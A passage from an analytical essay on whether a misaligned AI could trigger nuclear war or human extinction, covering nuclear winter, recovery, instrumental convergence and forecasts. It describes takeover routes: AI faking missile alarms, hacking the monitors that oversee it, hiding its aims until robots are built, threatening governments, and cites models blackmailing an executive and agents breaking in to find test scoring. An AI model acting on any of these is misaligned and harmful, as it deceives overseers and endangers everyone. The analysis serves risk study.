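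An earlier RAND report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which Moon also worked on, gives numbers for the last two points. It considers a hypothetical attack on every city of at least 10 million people, with 50 weapons of 15 kilotons used on each. There were 31 such cities in 2016, so the attack would take about 1,550 weapons. Even if nearly all the soot rose into the stratosphere, the total would be below 165 million tons, compared with an estimated 750 to 2,500 million tons from the asteroid. If only the low share that the Los Alamos team found rose that high, the total would be under 10 million tons.

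This comparison is less conclusive than it looks. It leaves out smaller cities, which the thousands of remaining warheads could hit. Willis and colleagues concede in a footnote that if every city of more than a million people burned under worst-case assumptions, the soot could reach an extinction-level amount. They consider it implausible that every city would burn that way, and the fuel measurements and wildfire data support them. The asteroid impact is also not a threshold for human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that scholars disagree about whether some people would survive a similar impact today. People can store food and build greenhouses, but they are large animals that need to eat every day.

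In 1976 the physicist Bernard Feld estimated that a ground explosion with one megaton of fission yield would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometers. Covering all the land on Earth would take 60,000 such weapons. Today's 12,187 warheads would cover about a fifth of the land if they were all that large, and most are much smaller. People in good shelters could also outlast the most dangerous period. Feld estimated that it would take more than a million megatons of fission for fallout that spreads worldwide to give the average person on Earth a lethal dose.

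Willis and colleagues conclude that only weapons designed and used to kill everyone could cause extinction. The strategist Herman Kahn called such a weapon a "doomsday machine", and no state is known to have built one. Robock expects severe nuclear winters and thinks civilization would be gone, but he also says that "we probably couldn't make ourselves go extinct that way".

Some publications are more pessimistic. The summary table in the 2024 RAND report still lists human extinction as a possible result of severe ecological damage from a nuclear war, which is hard to reconcile with the corresponding chapter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* describes a decade or more without growing seasons, though it calls extinction "debatable". According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*,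 a commission of *The Lancet* concluded in October 2026 that nuclear war and the malicious use of AI were the only two of 17 global threats with "extinction potential". Common Dreams reports that the commission based its argument about nuclear war on famine affecting every region. That is a good reason to expect deaths everywhere, but a famine in every country could still leave survivors in each.

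### Taking control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory they want. They show enough strength, and destroy enough of the other side's ability to resist, that the rest give up. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and led the country to surrender. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. It might also need less force, because it could influence what people believe and hire them to do its work.

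Readers of the Observatory's post objected that it changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone. The Observatory answered that controlling a population makes killing it much easier, as many genocides have shown.

The objection is right about the nuclear finding, because the Observatory's argument gives no reason to expect more deaths in a nuclear war than RAND does. But the argument does weaken Vermeer's broader conclusion that it would be very hard for AI to get rid of everyone. RAND's study looked at weapons that must kill everyone while people are free to scatter and hide, so it cannot settle how hard it would be to kill everyone once nobody could resist.

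Rotterdam also shows that taking control requires more than fear. The Dutch army surrendered to a force that had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI system without soldiers, police or robots would find it harder to turn a threat into daily control, though some people might collaborate, as some did in the Netherlands. The occupation ended after five years because powerful countries outside it fought their way in. If an AI system controlled every country, no outside country would be left to do that. The Dutch case is therefore good evidence that control can change hands with few deaths, but weaker evidence that it would last.

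### The case for recovery

Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that a collapse of civilization would probably not be permanent. Farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, which suggests that civilization does not depend on a lucky accident. Survivors would also have things the first farmers lacked, including domesticated crops and animals, books, and refined metal in the ruins. Ord doubts that a nuclear war would cause a worldwide collapse. He expects New Zealand to keep most of its technology and institutions, because it is an unlikely target and the surrounding ocean would moderate the cooling.

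In work for the research group Rethink Priorities, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether the collapse of civilization would lead directly to human extinction within decades. She considered cases as extreme as the death of 99.99 percent of humanity, which would leave about 800,000 people. The survivors would be scattered among many groups, so if one group died out, the others could still survive. They could live on stored food while they learned to farm, fish or gather. She concluded that extinction by this path was very unlikely.

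Stored food would help survivors less after a nuclear winter than after a pandemic. If a disease killed 90 percent of people quickly, the world's cereal stocks could feed the rest for about three years. In a nuclear winter, people would die because the food had run out, so most survivors would be those with a continuing source of food. Rodriguez's argument still holds for them, but they would have less stored food to live on while they learned new skills.

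Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, studied which countries would be the best refuges after an abrupt loss of sunlight. They found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could probably grow enough food for their own people. The largest of these might be able to keep some industry going if they could replace imported fuel, while the smaller ones would mainly keep people alive.

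### Four doubts about recovery

One doubt is genetic. In a small population, relatives have children together and genetic variety disappears. The share that remains after *t* generations is about

(1 − 1/(2N))^t

where *N* is the effective population, a count of the people who contribute evenly to the next generation, and is usually well below the actual headcount. If *N* is 50, about 63 percent of the variety is gone after 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years. If *N* is 1,000, only about 5 percent is gone. A few thousand people, the minimum Vermeer mentions, would therefore be enough if they could meet and marry. Isolated bands of 30 would be in much more danger, and for them bad harvests and accidents would probably do more harm than inbreeding.

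Knowledge may be harder to preserve than genes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the roughly 4,000 people of Tasmania, cut off by rising seas for thousands of years, gave up bone tools partly because their population was too small to keep complicated skills alive. Other researchers attribute the change to different needs. Survivors of a modern war would have books, but a village with no spare labor could do little with a book on making steel. Survivors could lose industry without losing farming, since far more people would know how to farm.

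Survivors would also have less fuel within easy reach. Britain industrialized by burning coal from shallow seams that miners have since emptied. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued for leaving some accessible coal in the ground, partly because survivors might need it. Large deposits remain near the surface, for example in Wyoming and Australia, and people could also use wood, water power and scrap metal. A shortage would more likely slow recovery than prevent it.

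The most serious of these doubts seems to be that further disasters could strike during a long recovery. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping it out in any year. At that rate, a 10,000-year recovery would carry a natural extinction risk of about 1 percent at most. But the estimate describes people spread over large parts of the world, and a few surviving communities would be easier to wipe out. They might also face dangers that earlier humans never did. A participant in the online discussion *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* does not regard nuclear war as a direct extinction risk, but points out that it could disrupt international cooperation, undo liberal democracy and release stocks of biological weapons while defenses against them were down.

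The RAND study also warns, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, of "a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving human population", because the survivors would be so vulnerable to the next catastrophe. This considerably qualifies the study's finding about nuclear winter, since a war that leaves a billion people alive can still contribute to extinction if another catastrophe strikes before they recover.

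### An enemy that outlives the war

All these recovery arguments concern survivors who face hunger, cold and bad luck. A misaligned AI that helped start the war and kept running might also search for people in hiding and change its approach as they adapted, though its hardware might not last. Vermeer's fourth requirement allows for such an enemy, but the work on natural recovery does not.

If a nuclear war cut the population from 6.7 billion to about 1 billion, an AI system trying to cause human extinction would still have most of its task ahead of it. The war would have divided the population by about seven, and reducing it to a few thousand would mean dividing it again by several hundred thousand. The survivors would be on their guard and living in the most self-sufficient places, farthest from targets. The Sociable quotes RAND's suggestion that an actor might combine methods, such as a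 pathogen and nuclear strikes on the remaining population centers. For those strikes, the actor would need control of warheads left over from the war.

A misaligned AI would also need machines or human helpers to reach scattered survivors. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from becoming AI-enabled adversaries. A commenter in the discussion *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* thinks nuclear war alone is very unlikely to kill everyone, but suggests that drone swarms might kill survivors in bunkers and that a rogue AI might be one of the parties fighting the war. Such machines would need charging and spare parts, and many of the machines would be in the rich cities that the war had burned.

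The refuges would lose much of their advantage if a hostile AI were present. New Zealand's distance protects it from blast and keeps out infected travelers, but it would not keep out software, and an AI system could use the country's working power grid and communications. A remote village without electricity would be harder to reach, but it could not rebuild civilization while staying hidden, because large fields, factories, roads and radio signals can be detected from a distance. The communities most likely to survive might therefore be the least able to recover, which could make a temporary collapse permanent.

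A misaligned AI could control the survivors of a nuclear war much more easily than it could cause human extinction. Survivors would need to know where food was, which areas were contaminated and how to repair equipment. An AI system that could answer those questions might become a region's only working source of advice, and it could decide who received help. People would have good reasons to accept its help, so the system would not need to threaten anybody. The governments best able to investigate it, in Washington, Moscow or Beijing, might no longer exist.

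The conquest of the Americas is the closest historical parallel, though the conquerors were human. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by Europeans killed 90 percent of the Indigenous population. Europe had also lost a third or more of its people to plague in the fourteenth century, but no outside power arrived to exploit it, and its states and towns recovered. In the Americas, colonists arrived with the epidemics and stayed. The Spanish defeated the Aztec and Inca states with small forces and many thousands of Indigenous allies, who had their own reasons to fight. Indigenous people did not go extinct, and tens of millions live in the Americas today, but most Indigenous people lost their land and self-government. Death rates alone do not fully explain the difference from Europe, since the Inca state could still field large armies when the Spanish arrived.

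The survivors of a nuclear war would have some advantages that the Aztecs and Incas lacked. If they knew an AI system was hostile, they could cut its power or refuse to repair its machines, and a system that depended on them for electricity would have to bargain. Countries such as Brazil and Australia might still have armies and engineers. But if the AI system had hidden its part in starting the war, the survivors would blame the other country and might rely on the system as one of the few things that still worked.

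## Whether a nuclear war would serve a misaligned AI's goals

An AI system that hid its part in a nuclear war might gain great influence over the survivors, but only if it still had computers, electricity and a way to repair them. The same conditions largely determine whether it would have a reason to start the war. Nobody knows of an AI system that has considered such a plan, so the evidence consists of arguments about what a system would gain and facts about how much AI relies on people today.

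### Why many goals favor survival and resources

The argument that a misaligned AI could have a motive for nuclear war starts from instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different purposes would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom later called this pattern instrumental convergence. For example, a system built to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody deletes it. It therefore has a reason to prevent its deletion, although nobody gave it that goal and it may feel nothing about its own existence.

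The argument does not apply equally to every system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources and continued operation could become valuable to a system in this way, depending on the system and its constraints. A program that does one small job and stops has little use for more computers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar concluded that the evidence did not justify great confidence in either direction, whether that power-seeking by misaligned AI is a major existential danger or that it is no danger at all. Some evidence has appeared since then. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been looking for information about how their test was scored, which is a small-scale instrumental goal.

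Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that misaligned power-seeking does not by itself imply a willingness to use any particular means. Nuclear war could still serve a misaligned AI's goals by making it harder for people to stop the system. People are its main obstacle because they run the power stations and can retrain or delete it. Governments that cooperated could search for its copies together, but governments at war would not share what they knew, would have other priorities, and might lose the ability to search at all.

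The Bolsheviks benefited from a war in this way. By 1917 Russia's army was falling apart after three years of fighting, and a small party took the capital with few deaths. Germany had helped by letting Lenin travel home across its territory, hoping to weaken an enemy. But the Bolsheviks also needed what was left of the old state, and hired tens of thousands of the tsar's former officers. A large nuclear war would leave much less to take over.

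### Why mutual destruction might not deter an AI system

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman argued that a misaligned AI might accept a nuclear war, and that mutually assured destruction "may have much less deterrent value on rogue AI". Developers constantly create and delete copies of a model during training, so any goals that survive training are unlikely to center on keeping one particular copy running. The system could accept losing nearly all its copies if a few remained, along with the means to rebuild industry.

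Shulman imagines a "seed" of remote facilities with enough equipment to make tools, which make better tools, until the facilities can replace their own parts faster than the parts wear out. He argues that once a misaligned AI had such seeds, nothing would stop it from using weapons of mass destruction to wreck everything outside them. The main limit he names is that the seed would have to be very large with current technology, and a smaller one would need technology that the AI had yet to develop.

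Some participants in online debates go further and argue that a nuclear exchange may be the easiest or fastest route to an AI takeover, because the weapons already exist and harm people more than machines. Others reply that the war would probably kill well under half of humanity, leaving billions of people who could resist. Although fallout and famine do not damage computers, they also kill the people who keep the machines running.

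### What AI systems need from people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR proposed a test of AI self-sufficiency in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population would pass if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power plants and data centers. To grow, the AI systems would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new power sources. Cotra writes that AI systems clearly cannot do this today. If they killed everyone before they could, they would stop running too. In Scientific American, Vermeer also lists the ability to run without people among the things an AI system would need to cause extinction.

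In a post, the research group AI Impacts described an AI system that kills everyone before it can support itself as committing potential "murder-suicide". Graphics chips, which run most AI systems, last about five to seven years. Much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is in the heads of engineers, who learn it through apprenticeship, and even other companies have struggled to copy it. An AI system could work out these skills for itself, but unless it practiced first, it would be risking its future on them. Practicing chip-making would be much easier to notice than hidden goals. One reader objected that the post overlooked obvious partial solutions because it did not look at the problem as a system trying to solve it would.

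*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026) gives two very different forecasts of how long this dependence will last. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Cotra and Lee agree that factories already make humanoid robots by the thousands and that these robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, which is improving quickly. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough, and he argues that a robot cannot replace a worker if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. He also expects the robots to spread slowly even after the technology works. Six years ago he reported on small sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to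 spread everywhere, and they are still far from common.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI civilization would need if robots did most of the work. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee guessed tens of millions, because the gaps are all over the world. If a mine in Chile supplies a vital material, someone has to be there to do the work that robots cannot. He also thinks that if every worker in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable.

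The plague in Cotra's test leaves every machine intact, while a nuclear war would destroy many of them. But a war, unlike the plague, would leave survivors, and an AI system that needed workers could direct them. Cotra describes unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI system tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

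In one online debate, a participant imagined the least an AI might need to rebuild without people. All humans have died, and a brilliant AI runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels from houses and data centers and build more robots from spare parts. An opponent had argued that power grids would collapse within days and the robots would break down within weeks or months, but conceded that a system with its own solar power could rebuild, painfully and slowly. The scenario is a fair point against the claim that an AI without people must quickly stop working. After a large nuclear war, though, soot would dim the sunlight that the panels need, and human survivors would be scavenging too.

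### What a war would do to computers and power

The United States and China are among the states best able to find and shut down a misaligned AI. Most of the world's AI computing is in the United States, and much of the rest is in China, so a war that crippled both states would also endanger much of the hardware the AI runs on.

Nuclear blasts would destroy some data centers, but losing electricity would probably stop more of them. The largest cluster is in Northern Virginia, roughly 40 kilometers from the Pentagon. One warhead on the Pentagon would leave most of those buildings standing, but they would probably lose grid power. Backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most, and refueling them would require delivering diesel through a country under nuclear attack.

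A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. In July 1962, an American test 400 kilometers above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometers away. The Electric Power Research Institute, which is funded by electricity companies, concluded in 2019 that a single burst could black out several American states, but probably not the whole country. A commission advising Congress had warned of much longer and wider failures. The institute considered only one weapon used on a country otherwise at peace, so its estimate is weak evidence about what would happen to the grid in a country that had also lost cities and repair crews.

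Chip factories are another weak point because there are few of them. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest patterns. A war involving China or Europe could end the supply of new chips even if every data center survived. Computing power would then decline slowly, since the surviving chips would keep working for some years, or longer if carefully kept cool and clean.

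An AI system that tricked two states into a war could not choose the targets either. Each side's forces would follow their own plans, and the war might stop after two explosions or spread to countries that the system needed intact. A war small enough to spare the AI hardware would probably also leave the people who control that hardware in place. For example, a limited war between India and Pakistan would leave nearly all the world's AI computing untouched, but the US and Chinese governments could still shut the system down.

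### Quieter ways to gain control

A misaligned AI could also cooperate with people until it no longer needed them. *One does not simply replace the humans*, a forum post, argues that cooperation benefits even a system that intends to do without humanity, because replacing human industry, from silicon mining to final assembly, takes a long time. The system could pretend to share people's goals while they built the robots that would replace them.

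In Shulman's main scenario, AI systems break into the computers that people use to monitor them, and the reports keep looking good. People go on building data centers, robots and automated weapons until the weapons stop obeying orders. Secrecy makes sense for the AI systems because there is a limited number of giant server farms, and people can find them.

Shulman expects governments to approve large robotic industries and automated forces if they distrust each other and worry about falling behind. A misaligned AI waiting for those industries could therefore gain from keeping two rivals afraid of each other without wanting them to fight, since a nuclear war would destroy the factories. This is a more plausible reason for it to exaggerate threats than a wish for war. Exaggerating threats could still lead to war, because fear is hard to control and makes a false alarm easier to believe.

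A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* objects to the idea that different goals lead to war. Economists often treat strangers, companies and countries as having entirely separate goals, yet their models rarely predict war as the normal result. War destroys things that both sides could have divided, so there is usually a deal that leaves both better off. This is a good reason to doubt that misalignment alone leads to violence. But both sides have to trust each other to keep a deal, and people who can retrain an AI next year would find it hard to promise convincingly that they won't. An AI that provoked a war between two states would also not suffer the damage in the same way as the states.

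In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction, though he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He thinks weaker AI systems would be more likely to kill large numbers of people, because they would have a harder time winning otherwise. Killing fewer people might help a system keep human allies, so the systems with the most reason to use violence are also the ones that most need the people it would kill.

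Greenblatt also expects many misaligned systems would care about people at least a little. That might be enough to keep people alive after a takeover, when sparing them would take a tiny share of the system's resources. He doubts such slight concern would prevent deaths during the takeover, when sparing people could make the takeover fail.

### Comparing war with waiting

A simple calculation can compare waiting with starting a war. Suppose a misaligned AI wants lasting control of resources. Its chance of success is

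waiting: (1 − d) × u

war: p × s × c

Here *d* is the chance that people stop the system if it waits, and *u* is its chance of gaining control if they don't. If it tries to start a war, *p* is the chance that it succeeds, *s* is the chance that enough hardware, power and repair capacity survive for it to keep running, and *c* is the chance that it then gains control. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. In every row, *p* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.5.

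| AI system | d | u | s | Waiting | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the human economy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Has its own robots and power | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Depends on the human economy, about to be shut down | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |
| Has its own robots and power, about to be shut down | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

For a system that depends on the human economy, waiting is 40 times as likely to succeed as trying to cause a war. Waiting would still be better if the numbers contained quite large errors. For example, if the system could cause a war with certainty, its chance of success would be 0.025, a quarter of its chance from waiting.

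In this example, robots and independent power make the system ten times more likely to survive a war, but waiting is still ten times better than war. The robots also improve its chances of taking control quietly. Self-sufficiency therefore doesn't give the system a reason to want a war, though it does remove a strong reason to avoid one.

The threat of shutdown can make war the better choice, because a system that people will almost certainly stop gains almost nothing by waiting. For the dependent system, war is better once *d* is above 98.75 percent. For the self-sufficient system the threshold is 95 percent, and at 99 percent war is five times as good as waiting. The worst case is a self-sufficient system facing certain shutdown, and no such system exists today.

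The dependent system's small advantage from war at 99 percent depends on the assumption that it has a 10 percent chance of causing one. If the chance were below 8 percent, waiting would be better. Ten percent seems far too high for a system that learns on Monday that its developers will delete it on Friday. Manipulating leaders takes weeks or months, and a false warning works best in a crisis, which the system would have to wait for. The developers could also still delete the system during the war, as long as they had power. The system would probably do better to copy itself to computers elsewhere or to bargain. Shulman describes an AI system that offers its services to a country lagging behind in AI, in return for server farms and robots.

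The formula also assumes a single choice between waiting and war, but a system whose plot failed unnoticed could go back to waiting. It would then lose nothing by trying to cause a war unless the war happened, so trying would be worthwhile whenever *s* × *c* was greater than the chance of success from waiting. For the dependent system, the threshold would fall from 98.75 to 87.5 percent, but it would stay at 98.75 percent if people always caught failed plots. Thoroughly investigating every false alarm, including harmless ones, may therefore discourage a misaligned AI from trying.

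Suppose that in the war between India and Pakistan, the hardware has a 0.95 chance of surviving but the AI has only a 0.01 chance of gaining control afterwards. The formula then gives 0.00095, which is worse for the AI than the larger war.

### An AI system with a narrow goal

An AI system could help cause a nuclear war that does not benefit it if it gives too little weight to the risk. Suppose an army gives an AI system the task of getting an enemy to withdraw troops from a border by Friday. If the system sends its own government accurate reports and the government applies mild pressure, the chance of withdrawal is 40 percent and the chance of nuclear war is 0.1 percent. If the system instead sends alarming reports that lead the government to make serious threats, the chance of withdrawal rises to 70 percent and the chance of nuclear war to 1 percent.

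If the system is scored one point for success and none for failure, a nuclear war counts the same as any other failure, and the system will choose the alarming reports. It would choose the accurate ones only if it treated a nuclear war as more than 33 times as bad as a withdrawal is good. Almost anyone would put that ratio far higher.

This system does not need robots, power stations or a plan for the years after the war, so the arguments about dependence on human industry do not apply to it. If it predicted the risk of war and went ahead anyway, the war would count as AI-induced. This motive seems the most plausible for AI systems of roughly today's kind. In Payne's war games, a deadline made one model much more willing to use nuclear weapons. But developers can test for this fault more easily than for a hidden plan, because the system has no reason to conceal it until it learns that honesty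 lowers its score.

### Threatening a war

An AI system could also threaten a war to get what it wants. Shulman discusses this mainly for biological weapons, which need much less equipment than nuclear ones. A government that discovered a misaligned AI would normally destroy the server farms running it, but might hesitate if the AI had shown it could kill most of the country's citizens. Shulman compares this to diplomacy with a nuclear power, where the threat holds off countermeasures but does not win control.

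Patel objected that governments would see where this was leading and would rather lose most of their people than give up power to the AI system for good. Shulman answered that leaders would have to choose between certain death now and the chance that the system would keep its promises. The system could use the time to build infrastructure that did not depend on people. It could also offer rewards, such as advanced technology for countries that cooperated, and threaten individual leaders.

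Nuclear threats would be harder for an AI system to make than biological ones. If it controlled no weapons, the most it could threaten would be to trick states into using theirs. But announcing that plan would make it less likely to work, because leaders who knew that an AI system meant to fake an attack would doubt the next warning and call each other to check. If it claimed to control weapons, governments would want proof, and any demonstration would help them work out where to look. A threat also ends the secrecy that protects an AI system while people can still find its computers.

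An AI system's threat to start a war that would destroy its own power supply is not very believable. Nuclear-armed states have the same problem, but an AI system's threat, like an automated one, might seem more believable than a state's if governments thought the system did not care whether most of its copies survived. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. The researchers designed the scenarios to leave few other options, so the results show only that models can resort to threats, not that they would threaten governments.

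Even a bluff could be dangerous. If an AI falsely warned several governments that it could fire their rivals' missiles, each might raise its alert level while checking the claim.

### What the comparison leaves out

The formula assumes a system that cares about long-run control, and some misaligned systems may not. AI Impacts points out that its argument against killing everyone would then no longer apply, because a system indifferent to the future has no reason to protect its power supply. But such a system would also have less reason to seek control. A few people kill others and then themselves, and an AI system could conceivably do something similar. A system whose goal was human deaths would also value the war, even if it destroyed the system's hardware.

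Rival AI systems would make waiting less attractive. Shulman notes that a system may prefer to act early because a newer model could replace it. Rendall and colleagues write that systems that do not prioritize power are likely to lose influence to those that do. With several misaligned systems, *d* would have to include the chance that a competitor wins first. However, a competitor that needed the same power grids would have a reason to expose a plot to start a war. Shulman also warns that disunited AI systems could destroy each other in a conflict that benefits only a third party.

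A system could also misjudge *s* or *d*. No AI system has ever rebuilt industry after a war, so its estimate of *s* would be a guess, and a system that overrated its own skills might start a war it could not survive. For *d*, suppose the true chance of being stopped is 90 percent. Waiting would then give the dependent system a chance of 0.02, eight times its chance with war. If the system mistook routine retraining for permanent deletion and put *d* at 99 percent, war would look slightly better, and the system would choose it.

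## Estimates of the probability

No published estimate seems to cover AI-induced nuclear war. Researchers have estimated the chances of related events: a nuclear war started by a false alarm, any nuclear war that kills millions, human extinction, and catastrophes that AI contributes to. Most of these estimates are people's judgments, and even those from models depend on judgments about things that have never happened.

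Adding these estimates together would not give the probability of a nuclear war caused by misaligned AI. A war that an AI system started by faking a missile attack would be a false-alarm war, a war that kills millions and an AI catastrophe, so the sum would count it three times. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett) describes 14 interrelated ways a nuclear war could start, which differ, for example, in whether a state intends to strike first and whether there is a false alarm. An AI system could start a war in several of these ways. The estimates also cover different periods and different amounts of harm.

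### War from a false alarm

Barrett and colleagues used their fault-tree model to estimate the yearly chance that a false alarm leads the United States or Russia to launch. These figures come from their June 2013 preprint, which differs in places from the published article. They started from the number of American warning conferences each year from 1977 to 1983, then estimated how often a false alarm would reach the president and how often the president would respond by launching. They assumed that a crisis like the one in 1962 starts in about 2 percent of years, with a range of 0 to 6 percent. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range.

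| Assumption about leaders | Mean chance per year | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
| Would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, then updated on the known cases. If leaders have held back in all *n* known cases, this method gives an average chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that they would launch in the next one. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives a chance of one in three. They acknowledge that the method is better at producing a range than a best estimate. Oddly, having fewer false alarms lowers the estimated chance that officers will dismiss the next one, because there are fewer examples of officers doing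 so.

The absence of a war is a weak test of the model. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war are strong evidence only against a chance above about 8 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, the chance of 37 years without one would still be 47 percent.

The closest case in the model to an AI deception is a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like an attack by the other power. Barrett and colleagues assumed that terrorists would strike at a random time, so only about one attempt in 850 would fall within a crisis. If leaders believe false warnings only during a crisis, the model's estimate of this danger is therefore tiny. An AI system that could wait for a crisis would not depend on chance timing, though it might have to wait decades. Barrett and colleagues warn that they may have neglected how an intelligent adversary would behave.

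### What forecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports the nuclear part of a tournament it ran in 2022, in which forecasters tried to persuade each other and then revised their answers. The table gives median answers.

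| Event | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 (2024 survey) | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| They kill over a tenth of humanity by 2050 (2022 tournament) | 3.4% | 1.8% | 6% |
| They kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| They leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 0.55% | 0.074% | 2% |

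The superforecasters gave a higher probability to a war that kills a tenth of humanity than to one that kills 10 million people, even though any war that does the first also does the second. The groups were not identical, the questions were asked two years apart, and one covered five more years, but the mismatch suggests that these small percentages could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The experts also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers for 2045 ranging from 1 to 18.5 percent.

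Barrett and colleagues' median of 0.9 percent a year implies a probability of about 17 percent over the 21 years to 2045. That is more than three times the experts' estimate, even though the model covers only false alarms between two countries and the experts considered every kind of nuclear war. How the model treats leaders probably explains much of the difference.

Both groups in the tournament thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. Dividing the 2100 figures suggests that if a nuclear catastrophe happened, the chance of near-total extinction would be about 2 percent according to the superforecasters and 7 percent according to the experts. These percentages are rough, because medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other and only 13 nuclear experts answered. Disagreement about nuclear winter was a major reason the answers varied. Forecasters also disagreed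 about how to use the historical record, and one team noted that different base rates changed the result by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters said they were unsure about the effect of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

The 2024 survey covered AI only through a policy of assessing AI risks. The median expert thought this policy would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster thought 7 percent. This suggests that many participants saw AI as a real part of nuclear risk. It does not show how large a part, since the policy might leave some of the danger in place, and participants may have had ordinary errors in mind rather than a system with goals of its own. The corresponding estimates for a better crisis communications network were higher, at 25 and 15 percent.

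### Estimates that start from AI

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke et al., 2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five explanations and "other". Seventy-five answered. The median probability for each of the five explanations, one of which was war, was between 10 and 12.5 percent. The respondents disagreed a great deal, and their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

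In the survey's war scenario, the immediate cause was "the deliberate actions of humans", such as the use of nuclear or other weapons. An AI-induced nuclear war could fit that description, because leaders would still order the launch. But respondents were probably thinking of wars that people chose for their own reasons.

In a survey by AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of extinction from human-level AI. Multiplying this by the result above gives roughly 0.5 to 1.3 percent for an AI-related war that ends in catastrophe. That range is more precise than the surveys justify, because they asked different people about different outcomes, and the war need not be nuclear or involve a misaligned system.

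Oliver Guest, in Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), estimates that AI makes nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30 percent more likely than it would otherwise be. If the chance without AI were 10 percent, it would therefore become 13 percent. He divides the increase among four pathways:

| Pathway | Share of the increase | Added to a 10% baseline |
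|---|---|---|
| States fear losing their ability to retaliate | 45% | 1.35 points |
| States delegate launch decisions to AI | 30% | 0.9 points |
| Leaders have worse information, including from hacking and deepfakes | 20% | 0.6 points |
| Autonomous conventional weapons cause escalation | 5% | 0.15 points |

Guest calls these numbers subjective and says he wrote the post quickly, mostly from reading he did in early 2022. He also assumes that transformative AI does not arrive, which excludes the systems that might be most capable of deceiving a government. The third pathway is the closest to a war caused by AI, but the hackers he has in mind are states and terrorists.

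Guest's largest pathway also conflicts with the 2024 survey, in which the median participant would not have changed their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. Guest himself gives reasons to doubt this pathway. For example, the United States could reportedly track Soviet submarines for much of the Cold War, and no nuclear strike followed.

### What a record of zero shows

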